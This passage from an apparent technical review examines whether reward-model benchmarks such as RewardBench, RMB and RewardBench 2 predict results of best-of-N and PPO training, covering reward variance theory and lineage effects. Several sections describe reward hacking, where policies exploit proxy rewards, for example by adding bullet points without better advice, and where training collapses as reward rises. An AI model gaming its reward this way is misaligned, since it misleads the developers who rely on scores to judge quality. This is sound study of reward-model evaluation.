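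The PPO correlation is less certain than it looks. In an appendix, Wen and colleagues report PPO results for the same reward models with several KL penalties. With no penalty, the Spearman correlation was 0.48, although the main experiment used the same setting and found 0.61. They don't explain the difference. The correlation was 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05 and 0.63 with 0.10. PPO therefore seems somewhat less predictable than best-of-N, but the size of the gap depends on the settings and on chance. The 90 combinations also come from only ten reward models, so they provide much less information than 90 separate experiments would.

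Randomly flipped labels are also a fairly mild error. A real reward model may prefer long answers on every prompt, which a policy can learn to exploit. To test other differences, the team trained some proxies from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and others on increasingly large portions of the training data. With best-of-N, accuracy predicted the outcome much less well for the proxies that differed in the amount of training data.

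They also tested public reward models by using best-of-32 to choose answers to MT-Bench questions, then having GPT-4o rate the chosen answers. Reward models with higher RewardBench scores generally chose higher-rated answers, though results again varied among models with similar scores. This is more favorable to RewardBench than the Arena votes were, but best-of-32 is a different use of a reward model from DPO training, and GPT-4o may not share the voters' preferences.

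### Which test pairs predict the result

Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing reward models on answers from the policy that the developer will optimize. For best-of-N, accuracy on Llama's own answers had a Spearman correlation of 0.64 with the outcome, compared with 0.70 for answers from Vicuna 7B and 0.75 for the original RewardBench answers. For PPO, Llama's own answers gave the highest correlation, but at 0.65 it was only slightly above the 0.61 for the original answers.

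This result seems to weaken the case for testing on a policy's own answers only when the candidate reward models are closely related. All ten reward models had the same base model and mostly the same training labels, so they probably shared any stylistic preferences. Reward models from different developers don't share them, and the comparison of sixteen test designs found that style could then ruin a test.

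The quality of the answers mattered more. The team sorted many answers to each prompt by golden score and built test pairs from different parts of the ranking. The most predictive pairs for best-of-N had a middling chosen answer and a poor rejected one, while those for PPO had a very good chosen answer and a middling rejected one. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO changes the policy more aggressively, so the policy soon writes mostly high-ranking answers. That makes sense for PPO but doesn't fully explain the best-of-N result, since best-of-1,280 also selects from the very top of the ranking.

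The correlation also depends on the kind of prompt. The next table shows the Spearman correlation between accuracy and outcome when both are measured on the same category of RewardBench prompts.

| Category | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Chat Hard | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Code | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Math | 0.610 | 0.145 |
| Safety | 0.69 | 0.53 |

With best-of-N, a reward model's accuracy on math was by far the best predictor of the math outcome. Accuracy in the other four categories had correlations of only 0.24 to 0.34 with that outcome. With PPO, math accuracy was the worst predictor of the five, and even safety accuracy had a higher correlation with the math outcome, at 0.31. Wen and colleagues suggest that prompt types influence one another during PPO. Best-of-N handles each prompt separately, but PPO trains one policy on all of them, so a reward model's mistakes on chat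 prompts can change how the policy does math.

The 0.145 shows that a good math score is a poor guide to how math performance will change when the policy trains on a broad mixture of prompts. It doesn't show that math tests are useless for PPO in general, because a team that trains on math alone would have less of this problem.

Rewording the test prompts had a similar effect. As GPT-4o paraphrased more of them, the correlation with best-of-N outcomes remained fairly stable, but the correlation with PPO outcomes steadily weakened.

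### More answers or more prompts

With five answers per prompt instead of two, a tester can compare ten pairs. The Spearman correlation then rose from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-N and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. The best measure the team tried, a rank correlation developed by Sourav Chatterjee, reached 0.68 for best-of-N and 0.69 for PPO. All these gains are small, and the two-answer figures themselves varied by 0.04 to 0.05 depending on which answers the team sampled.

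Extra answers also cost money to label. Ranking five answers takes about seven comparisons, which could instead label one pair from each of seven prompts. Wen and colleagues simulated this choice with labellers who made random mistakes. At an equal number of comparisons, more answers per prompt helped with best-of-N, though the benefit soon leveled off, and brought no significant advantage for PPO. A team that has a fixed labelling budget and plans to use PPO therefore has little reason to collect long rankings.

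The team also tested expected calibration error, which uses the sizes of the score gaps. It compares the confidence implied by each gap, under the Bradley-Terry formula, with how often the reward model is right. Its correlation with the outcome was only 0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO, so good calibration evidently doesn't mean that the score gaps will help training.

### How much of a score gain is real

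Accuracy would predict overoptimization exactly if reward models made only one simple kind of error. Suppose the proxy score is the golden score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with variances s² and n². When optimization raises the average proxy score by some amount, the golden score rises by a fixed fraction of it:

d = s² / (s² + n²)

Wen and colleagues calculated the relation between d and pairwise accuracy numerically, but it also has an exact form:

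d = sin²(π × (accuracy − 1/2))

where π is the number 3.14. At 90% accuracy, about 90% of the gain in proxy score is real. At 75% accuracy half of it is real, and at 60% only about a tenth. Under this model the golden score never falls, however hard the developer optimizes.

The best-of-N results matched it only sometimes. When the golden reward model was trained on unflipped labels, the golden score hardly fell under strong optimization. When the golden model was trained with 15% of its labels flipped, the golden score declined noticeably for nearly all proxies, including some about as accurate as those in the first case. Accuracy measures how often a reward model is wrong on ordinary pairs, but not whether its errors are random or concentrated in the answers that optimization will find.

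### Why small score gaps slow training

Razin and colleagues at Princeton University studied a different limitation. Even a reward model that makes no ranking errors can be a poor training signal if it gives nearly the same score to every answer the policy is likely to write.

They measure this with reward variance. For a prompt x and a policy π, it is

reward variance = average of (r(x, y) − m)² over answers y from π

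where m is the average score of the policy's answers to x. It also equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two randomly drawn answers. Because answers count in proportion to their probability, the same reward model can have a high variance with one policy and a low variance with another.

PPO is a policy gradient method, meaning that it repeatedly changes the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the average score fastest. That direction, the gradient, is

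gradient = average of (r(x, y) − m) × ∇ log π(y given x)

The second factor is the change in parameters that makes answer y more likely. The first factor sets the size and sign of that change. If all likely answers score close to m, the first factor is close to zero for each, and so is the gradient. Small changes to the policy then barely affect the average score, so the training objective is nearly flat.

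A flat start would not matter much if the gradient grew quickly. Razin and colleagues proved that it doesn't. The length of the gradient is at most a constant times the cube root of the reward variance, and while the gradient is small, the variance can grow only slowly. The time needed to improve the policy by a given amount is therefore at least

constant / (reward variance)^(1/3)

with the variance averaged over the training prompts. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time by a factor of 10. The limit applies to the true reward as well as to the proxy's own score.

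The theorem covers any language model that chooses each token with a softmax function, as long as the rewards are bounded. It assumes exact gradients and extremely small training steps, whereas real training estimates gradients from samples. The constant depends on the KL penalty, the answer length and how sensitive the model's output is to its parameters. In theory that sensitivity could grow during training and make up for low variance.

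### Same picks, weaker signal

A small example shows how this differs from best-of-N. Suppose a policy gives four answers to a prompt, each with 25% probability, and their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. Reward model A scores each answer at its true quality. Model B keeps the same order but shrinks every gap to a tenth of its size. Model C keeps A's wide gaps but swaps the middle two answers.

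| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of answer 1 (quality 0.9) | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.9 |
| Score of answer 2 (quality 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.4 |
| Score of answer 3 (quality 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.6 |
| Score of answer 4 (quality 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.1 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Reward variance | 0.085 | 0.00085 | 0.085 |
| Probability of answer 1 after one step | 27.6% | 25.3% | 27.6% |
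| Gain in average true quality | 0.021 | 0.002 | 0.019 |

This step is for the simplest possible policy, which has one adjustable number (a logit) for each answer. A step of size 1 changes each logit by the answer's probability times the difference between its score and the average. For answer 1, the change is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 with model A and 0.01 with model B.

Models A and B make the same pick from every possible sample, so no best-of-N test could distinguish them. But in training, model B produces a tenth of model A's improvement. Model C gets one pair in six wrong, yet the first training step with it improves the policy almost nine times as much as the first step with model B.

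In this example, multiplying B's scores by ten and shifting them would solve the problem. Some training methods do something similar automatically. GRPO, a common alternative to PPO, samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score and divides by its standard deviation, so it would treat models A and B identically. In preliminary tests with real training, however, Razin and colleagues report that scaling up all rewards did not change their results. They point out that a small gradient estimated from a few samples may be mostly noise, which scaling also amplifies.

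### What the theorems say about accuracy

Two further theorems show that a reward model's accuracy doesn't determine how quickly training improves the policy. They apply to any starting policy and a target improvement that at least one answer is good enough to provide. With some perfectly accurate reward model, training takes arbitrarily long to reach the target. With another that is almost completely inaccurate, training reaches it in a time roughly proportional to 1/p, where p is the starting probability of the good answer. The accurate model ranks the answers correctly but gives all the likely ones almost equal scores, while the inaccurate model scores the good answer far above the rest and ranks nearly all the others in the wrong order.

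The other theorem is that the best reward model can depend on the policy. Two reward models might each give a high score to a different good answer and the same low score to everything else. A policy that sometimes writes one of these answers but almost never the other learns quickly from the reward model that gives a high score to the answer it writes, and hardly at all from the other reward model. Two policies can therefore learn best from different reward models even if they start at the same average quality.

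Both theorems use "tabular" policies like the one in the example, in which every complete answer has its own parameter. In a real language model, making one answer more likely also changes the probability of similar ones. The results for fast training also require the KL penalty to be small enough. The theorems show only that such reward models exist, not that developers often encounter them. Razin and colleagues stress that accurate reward models are not inherently bad for training, and that inaccurate ones are usually more vulnerable to overoptimization during long training runs.

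For best-of-N, a perfectly accurate reward model is provably optimal for every policy and every N, because the answer with the highest score is always the best one in the sample. The proof doesn't extend to reward models whose pairwise accuracy is high but not perfect.

### Testing the theory on Pythia

The main experiment used ArmoRM as the true reward and Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, as the policy. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on prompts from UltraFeedback, replacing the dataset's answers to some or all of the prompts with pairs the policy had written. A sixth reward model was a copy of ArmoRM with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half of the training prompts. On those prompts, this keeps the order of each prompt's answers but nearly removes the gaps between their scores. To compare the spread of scores fairly, the team put every reward model on a common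 overall scale.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy, policy's answers | Accuracy, UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's answers | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.62 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.44 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with shrunken scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM (the true reward) | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

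The experiments used RLOO, a policy gradient method that needs less computation than PPO, to train the policy. Training on the copy with shrunken scores improved true quality much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. During roughly the first pass through the prompts, training on an imperfect reward model could raise the true reward faster than training on the true reward. Over longer runs, the gains from the imperfect models leveled off sooner and could turn into losses.

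After half a pass through the training data, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward across the six reward models. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own answers and −0.51 for accuracy on the UltraFeedback answers. An average of reward variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94.

The negative correlations result partly from the experiment's design, as Razin and colleagues acknowledge, because one of the six models has perfect accuracy but an artificially low variance. That model gives the policy almost no guidance on half of the prompts, so slower progress is unsurprising. Among the five ordinary reward models, higher variance always comes with higher accuracy on the policy's own answers, so comparing them can't show which of the two properties helped.

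The paper's other setups, all with the smaller Pythia 1B, also give reason for caution. The table gives correlations with the gain in true reward after half a pass.

| Setup | Reward variance | Accuracy, policy's answers | Variance and accuracy combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, Pythia 2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia 1B, different score scaling | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
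| Pythia 1B, different true reward | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 1B, first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

Reward variance predicted the proxy's own score much better, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.98. This fits the theory, which concerns how fast training can progress. Whether training improves true quality also depends on accuracy, and the measure combining variance and accuracy did well in four of the five setups. In the fifth, all the reward models except the artificial one had very similar variances, so there were smaller differences for the measure to detect.

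### The best reward model depends on the policy

Razin and colleagues then trained six policies with four public reward models. The first row of the table gives each reward model's RewardBench score. The other rows show the gain in ArmoRM's score after one pass through the prompts, averaged over three runs.

| Policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
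| *RewardBench score* | 90.9 | 88.4 | 74.5 | 65.4 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The reward model with the highest RewardBench score was best for four of the six policies, although its lead on the last of the four was within the margin of error. For the fine-tuned 1B Llama, a reward model that scored 16 points lower on RewardBench was clearly better. Averaged over all six policies, the first three reward models scored almost the same, at 0.181, 0.174 and 0.177, and only RM-Gemma-2B was noticeably lower, at 0.152. RewardBench scores were useful here for identifying the weak candidate but were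 little help in choosing among the others.

Reward variance alone would have been a worse guide. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance with every policy, and training against it raised its own score the most each time. But it was never the best for true quality, because its large score gaps too often favored the wrong answer.

The training method also changed the order of the reward models. With GRPO in place of RLOO, the four reward models were nearly tied for the fine-tuned 1B Llama, and the RewardBench leader had the lowest average gain for Pythia 1B. Malik and colleagues later found that results also depended on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same model family.

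### Attempts to raise the variance

If low reward variance slows training, a developer could try to increase the variance. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the scores within each group of sampled answers to make their variance as large as possible, while keeping the average score the same and never reversing the order of two answers. The paper reports faster training than with ordinary GRPO.

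The solution has at most three different scores: the highest allowed, the lowest allowed and perhaps one value in between. On a scale from 0 to 1, for example, model A's scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 become 1, 1, 0 and 0. The variance rises from 0.085 to 0.25, but the policy no longer learns that the first answer is better than the second. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a larger variance can't by itself explain the faster training. The new spacing of the scores must matter too, so this is not a clean test of the theory of Razin and colleagues.

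GRPO gets no reward signal from a prompt when all the sampled responses receive the same score. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this case with 190 MATH problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts. With answers marked only right or wrong, the reward signal vanished and the KL penalty dominated the updates. A reward model that scored the steps or the style could still give responses to such problems different scores, but the differences would help only if they reflected real quality.

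### Errors that don't hurt, and errors that help

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) from the Princeton group returned to the question of which ranking errors matter. They proved in a simplified setting that many errors have little effect on policy gradient training. A wrong score changes little if the policy almost never writes that answer. It also usually changes little if it stays below the policy's average score, unless the answer is one of the best.

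Some reward model errors speed up training. Suppose a policy writes a mediocre answer with a true score of 0.6 half of the time and an excellent answer with a true score of 0.9 1% of the time, and every other answer scores 0. In a simple model with one logit per answer, the mediocre answer's logit at first rises about 25 times as fast as the excellent one's, because the policy writes it much more often. Training can then stall around the mediocre answer for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre answer 0 would be less accurate but would steer the policy towards the excellent one.

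Shang and colleagues used this analysis to build versions of pairwise accuracy that give more weight to harmful errors. In experiments with Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these versions usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than ordinary accuracy did. But the correlations could be weak, so the new measures don't yet replace a trial run with the actual policy.

### Equal accuracy, opposite results

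A more recent comparison shows how much accuracy can miss with current models. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied generative reward models, which write an explanation before choosing between two answers. They compared RRM-32B, a specialized reward model, with the general-purpose Qwen3-14B by using each to train the same Qwen3-8B policy.

| | RRM-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
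| Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% |
| Accuracy, RewardBench 2 | 88.5% | 87.9% |
| Accuracy, human votes from PPE | 65.1% | 65.2% |
| Correct choices with a poor explanation, HelpSteer3 | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| Correct choices with a poor explanation, RewardBench 2 | 36.7% | 20.1% |
| Correct choices with a poor explanation, PPE | 62.4% | 36.9% |

Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on general, science, coding and instruction-following tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B differed in accuracy by less than a point on all three benchmarks, so a developer could not have predicted these results from accuracy.

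To find the cause, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro compare each explanation with a reference explanation. RRM-32B chose the right answer for a poor reason, such as the answer's use of bullet points, much more often than the other reward model did. A policy can learn to add bullet points without giving better advice. This account is plausible, but it is based on only two reward models. Gemini also wrote the reference explanations, so the comparison may partly measure how similar a model's reasoning is to Gemini's.

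Accuracy is also a poor predictor of downstream performance when users want different things. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual preferences. Its ranking of reward models had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with their best-of-N ranking and 0.37 with their PPO ranking. Two older personalized tests did worse, with correlations of 0.03 to 0.14. Unlike in the experiments of Wen and colleagues, PPO performance was no harder to predict than best-of-N performance. Still, correlations this low are a weak basis for choosing a reward model for either use.

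## RMB and RewardBench 2, benchmarks with more than two answers

The first RewardBench left open whether a high score leads to better answers in practice. RMB (2024) and RewardBench 2 (2025) were designed to be closer to practice by giving the reward model more than two answers to each prompt. RewardMATH had already done this for math, and these two benchmarks cover the broad mix of requests that chatbots receive. Both papers also tested whether the scores predicted results in use.

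### Prepared lists and sampled answers

Both benchmarks base their scoring on best-of-N sampling. A reward model passes a prompt only if it scores the one right answer above all the wrong ones, which is harder than judging pairs. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, a reward model that gets 90% of pairs right would pass about 78% of prompts with three wrong answers. Scoring at random would pass 25%.

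In an actual best-of-N test, the policy generates the candidate answers. They may all be right on an easy question and all wrong on a hard one, and in both cases the choice of reward model makes no difference. A prepared list always has exactly one right answer, so the score resembles best-of-4 accuracy for a policy that is right a quarter of the time on every prompt, and few real policies are like that.

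The wrong answers differ too. They usually come from several models, which brings back the misleading style cues of the earlier pairwise tests. Three wrong answers are also unlikely to include the rare one that a reward model badly overrates.

With a prepared list, every reward model scores the same few stored answers, so the tester doesn't need a policy to generate new ones. Someone has to judge each answer only once, so a list can also cover requests for advice or writing, where no program can check the answers.

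### How RMB works

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) takes most of its prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The helpfulness prompts cover 12 kinds of task, such as coding, translation and role play. The harmlessness prompts are meant to elicit harmful text in 12 categories, from violent crime to privacy. The team dropped helpfulness prompts that a weak model (Vicuna 7B) handled well and harmlessness prompts that an early Mistral model handled safely.

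Fourteen language models answered the prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo graded the answers. For each prompt, it first listed up to five features that a good answer should have. It then graded each answer from 1 to 5, depending on how many of those features the answer had. Two answers could form a pair if their grades differed, but by less than 2.5. A best-of-N list has a winner and at least two answers with lower grades.

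| Goal | Prompts | Pairs | Best-of-N lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2,134 | 10,067 | 2,109 |
| Harmlessness | 1,021 | 7,064 | 1,677 |

In RMB's harmlessness set, if two answers are equally safe, the one with more useful guidance gets the higher grade, so a reward model has to do more than prefer refusals. RewardBench's safety pairs can't test whether a model makes this distinction between safe answers.

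RMB's main weakness is that its labels come from GPT-4. In a sample, people agreed with GPT-4's choice on about 75% of the helpfulness pairs and 78% of the harmlessness pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as a judge, agreed with it on 83.8% of all the helpfulness pairs. If a language model can match the labels better than people do, a high score may partly reflect preferences similar to GPT-4's.

### What the RMB scores show

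The table gives the accuracy of seven ordinary reward models and two language models acting as judges (marked with an asterisk). The overall score is the average of the four columns before it.

| Model | Helpfulness, lists | Helpfulness, pairs | Harmlessness, lists | Harmlessness, pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o* | 63.9% | 81.5% | 68.2% | 81.4% | 73.8% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 60.4% | 77.4% | 67.4% | 79.5% | 71.2% |
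| Claude 3.5 Sonnet* | 70.5% | 83.8% | 51.8% | 76.4% | 70.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.7% | 78.1% | 60.3% | 75.9% | 69.3% |
| Eurus-RM-7b | 67.9% | 81.8% | 54.3% | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| Internlm2-7b-reward | 62.6% | 78.2% | 56.3% | 71.2% | 67.1% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 63.6% | 78.7% | 49.7% | 66.3% | 64.6% |
| Internlm2-20b-reward | 58.5% | 76.3% | 49.9% | 67.0% | 62.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 47.2% | 65.3% | 56.1% | 72.1% | 60.2% |

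Starling, an early RewardBench leader that newer models had long overtaken there, did best of the ordinary reward models. The 27B Skywork model, which led RewardBench in late 2024, came near the bottom, possibly because of the same software setting suspected in the Chatbot Arena experiment. The original Skywork model and its retrained version 0.2 are only half a point apart on RewardBench 2, but on RMB's lists the original averaged 51.7%, while version 0.2 reached 61.5% in tests by Liu, Zeng and colleagues.

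Across all 19 reward models in the published results, the helpfulness and harmlessness rankings have a correlation of about +0.67. Among the top ten, the correlation was −0.57, and Zhou and colleagues concluded from this that it is hard for a reward model to judge both well. But choosing the top ten by overall score tends to produce a negative correlation by itself, because a model that is weak on one goal can only reach the top ten by being strong on the other.

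They also found that lists and pairs rank the models similarly for helpfulness (a rank correlation of 0.93) but less so for harmlessness (0.65). Nearly all of this difference comes from two Skywork "critic" models, each of which has the same harmlessness score on lists as on pairs (61.4% for one and 57.8% for the other). A list requires several correct comparisons, so the matching scores look like a copying error. Without these two models the harmlessness correlation is 0.91, so the two formats rank most models similarly.

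### RMB compared with best-of-5 results

To validate the benchmark, the team had eight ordinary reward models pick the best of five answers to prompts from three other tests: MixEval (questions with known answers), Arena-Hard (difficult user requests) and AdvBench (attempts to obtain harmful text). In most runs all five answers came from one policy, and in some they came from five small models of similar ability.

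RMB's ranking of the reward models correlated positively with these results. Lists usually predicted them better than pairs did, and RewardBench predicted them poorly. Zhou and colleagues published the correlations in charts without exact values. The scale on their summary chart runs from −0.3 to 0.6, so RMB's correlations there are moderate at most. With eight reward models, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant.

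Five of these reward models were also tested in the Chatbot Arena experiment, which allows a rough outside check. Their helpfulness scores correlate with the Arena results at about 0.54 for lists and 0.50 for pairs, compared with −0.85 for RewardBench. Five models are too few to show that lists are better than pairs. The larger gap with RewardBench suggests that the choice of prompts and answers mattered more than the number of answers.

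Zhou and colleagues did not test PPO, which they considered too slow and unstable. Their validation therefore supports RMB mainly as a guide to best-of-N sampling.

### RewardBench 2 and its six domains

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 to replace the original RewardBench. The ICLR 2026 website lists the paper as *RewardEval*. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unreleased requests from real users, and the team checked them for overlap with 20 common tests. In five of the six domains, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones.

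| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer wrong | Standard error at 70% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors | 2.1 points |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Breaking a rule such as "answer without the letter u" | 3.6 |
| Math | 183 | A wrong result | 3.4 |
| Safety | 450 | Complying when it should refuse | 2.2 |
| Focus | 495 | Answering a slightly different question | 2.1 |
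| Ties | 102 | Any invalid answer, where several answers are valid | 4.5 |

The team took some precautions against misleading cues. For precise instructions, one model wrote all four answers to a prompt, so that differences in general quality would not obscure whether an answer followed the instruction. For math, the team used majority voting to propose labels, and a person then checked every item.

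Some wrong answers are still artificial. In Factuality, some came from models told to insert subtle errors, and reward models caught these more easily than errors that models made on their own. This supports Frick and colleagues' objection to manufactured mistakes. In Focus, the wrong answers respond to a rewritten version of the prompt, and the best reward models score above 98%, so this domain barely separates them.

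Ties is the only domain that tests whether a reward model scores several correct answers about equally and well above any wrong one. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers. Part of the Ties score depends on whether every valid answer outscores every invalid one, and the other part on whether the gap between valid and invalid answers is larger than the spread among the valid ones. Suppose "red" scores 3.0, "green" 2.5 and "brown" 2.3. The order is right, but the gap of 0.2 is smaller than the spread of 0.5, so the reward model fails the second part. In reinforcement learning, it would push the policy towards "red" more strongly than away from "brown". Ties is one of the few benchmark scores that use the sizes of the gaps between rewards, which also determine reward variance.

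The final score gives the six domains equal weight, so one Ties prompt counts as much as almost five Focus prompts. For the leading model, the standard error of the final score is about 1.1 points, roughly twice that of the original RewardBench. About 90% of the variance comes from the three small domains. On math alone, two models scoring near 70% could differ by several points just because of which prompts were sampled.

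By the bell-curve estimate above, going from one wrong answer per prompt to three would by itself lower a 90% score by 12 points. So more than half of the 20-point drop from the original benchmark could come from the new format, and the rest from harder material.

### The current ranking

Here are some of the leading models in Malik and colleagues' ranking. An asterisk marks a language model acting as a judge. For general-purpose judges, the team tried two sets of instructions and reported the better result.

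| Model | Average | Math | Precise instructions | Factuality | Ties | Safety | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 77.6 | 66.3 | 84.6 | 81.2 | 96.7 | 98.4 |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B* | 82.1 | 72.7 | 54.4 | 87.2 | 90.1 | 91.3 | 96.8 |
| PGRM (Databricks) | 80.0 | 74.0 | 50.6 | 79.4 | 88.9 | 92.9 | 94.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro* | 79.5 | 89.8 | 61.9 | 75.5 | 81.1 | 88.1 | 80.5 |
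| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7 | 70.0 | 37.2 | 78.5 | 83.2 | 95.8 | 95.4 |
| Claude Opus 4* | 76.5 | 74.9 | 41.9 | 82.7 | 83.7 | 89.5 | 86.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 75.3 | 67.2 | 37.5 | 76.7 | 81.8 | 96.9 | 91.7 |

A team that works on math would do better with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranks fifth overall but scores 12 points higher than the top model in math. Newer benchmarks also disagree with one another. QRM-Gemma-2-27B ranks eighth here but did worst on the five newer scores that Liu, Zeng and colleagues collected.

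The judges near the top of this ranking date from 2025, so current models might do better. As of August 2026, Stanford AIMS Lab's database had results for 188 models and did not list the benchmark as saturated.

### Strong results for best-of-16

Malik and colleagues first validated RewardBench 2 with 113 reward models. Tülu 3 8B SFT, an Ai2 model that has had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests. The tests covered math, coding, general reasoning, factual questions, instruction following and chat. Each reward model then selected the answers it scored highest. RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of the selected answers.

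The factuality domain best predicted the overall result. The math domain predicted math and coding results especially well, so a team with a narrow purpose can learn something from a single domain despite the small number of prompts.

With 113 reward models, this is much firmer evidence than the correlations from eight or nine models in other studies. But the models varied widely in quality, and some were bad on purpose, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Across the 17 of the team's own reward models with full results, the correlation between RewardBench 2 and best-of-16 is 0.91, but it falls to about 0.65 without the three that the team deliberately trained on flipped labels. A developer choosing among good candidates should expect a correlation closer to 0.65.

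The team also deliberately chose a weak policy, because stronger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, got so many answers right that the 16 samples differed too little to separate the reward models. That was reasonable for the experiment, but it means the 0.87 may not apply to a strong policy on tests where it already gets most answers right.

### The lineage effect in PPO

For the second validation, the team used the same 17 reward models to train Tülu 3 8B SFT with PPO. Before PPO, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The table shows eight of the runs. In the second column, "Tülu" is a set of about 270,000 preference pairs and "Skywork" is a set of about 80,000.

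| Reward model built on | Training pairs | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Both | 85.9 | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B RL | Both | 83.7 | 68.5 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 76.2 | 55.5 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 77.0 | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu, flipped labels | 67.9 | 41.4 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
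| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 87.1 | 65.8 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu | 89.3 | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | 88.9 | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

Nine reward models from the Tülu family were trained on prompts like those in the PPO run. Their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, but their policies all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The lowest-scoring reward model produced a slightly better policy than the highest-scoring one. Once a reward model was decent, a higher benchmark score brought no visible benefit. Ai2's DPO version of the policy, trained on the same kind of preference data, scored 60.3, so most of these PPO runs did not beat DPO, which is a simpler method.

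The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest RewardBench 2 scores of all 17, but the policies trained with them improved by only 0.4 to 2.3 points. Malik and colleagues attribute this to lineage, since the reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the policies from Tülu 3 8B. Both starting models descend from the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ only in their later training. Changing the strength of the KL penalty did not remove the gap. Reward models trained only on Skywork's pairs, whose prompts differ from those in the PPO run, also did worse, but by less.

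A best-of-N test would not have revealed the problem to the developers. The three Llama-based reward models had the best best-of-16 results of the 17, even though the answers came from the same policy that PPO then trained. Among the 14 reward models trained on normal labels, the correlation with the PPO results is about −0.8 for the original RewardBench, −0.7 for RewardBench 2, −0.5 for best-of-16 and −0.3 for human-vote accuracy on Preference Proxy Evaluations. These correlations are negative because the sample includes five mismatched reward models with high scores, so they don't mean that high scores are harmful in general.

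One possible cause of the poor PPO results is that reward models favor answers from their own model family. In a separate test with 977 prompts and answers from eight language models, reward models built on Tülu, Llama or Qwen each ranked their own family's answers somewhat higher than the other reward models did. PPO with a Llama-based reward model might therefore pull a Tülu policy towards Llama's style. Malik and colleagues did not test whether this small bias causes the poor results.

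The evidence for the lineage effect is also narrow. All three reward models with a different ancestor come from the same Llama checkpoint, and the experiment used only one policy. It also left out reward models that tokenize text differently from Tülu, which excluded Qwen. But in an experiment by Liu, Zeng and colleagues, a Qwen policy gained more from a V2 reward model built on Llama than from one built on Qwen. The two teams measured success with different tests, which may explain part of the disagreement. A mismatch in lineage is a good reason to run a short training trial before committing to a reward model, but it is not enough to reject one.

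### Copying the recipe

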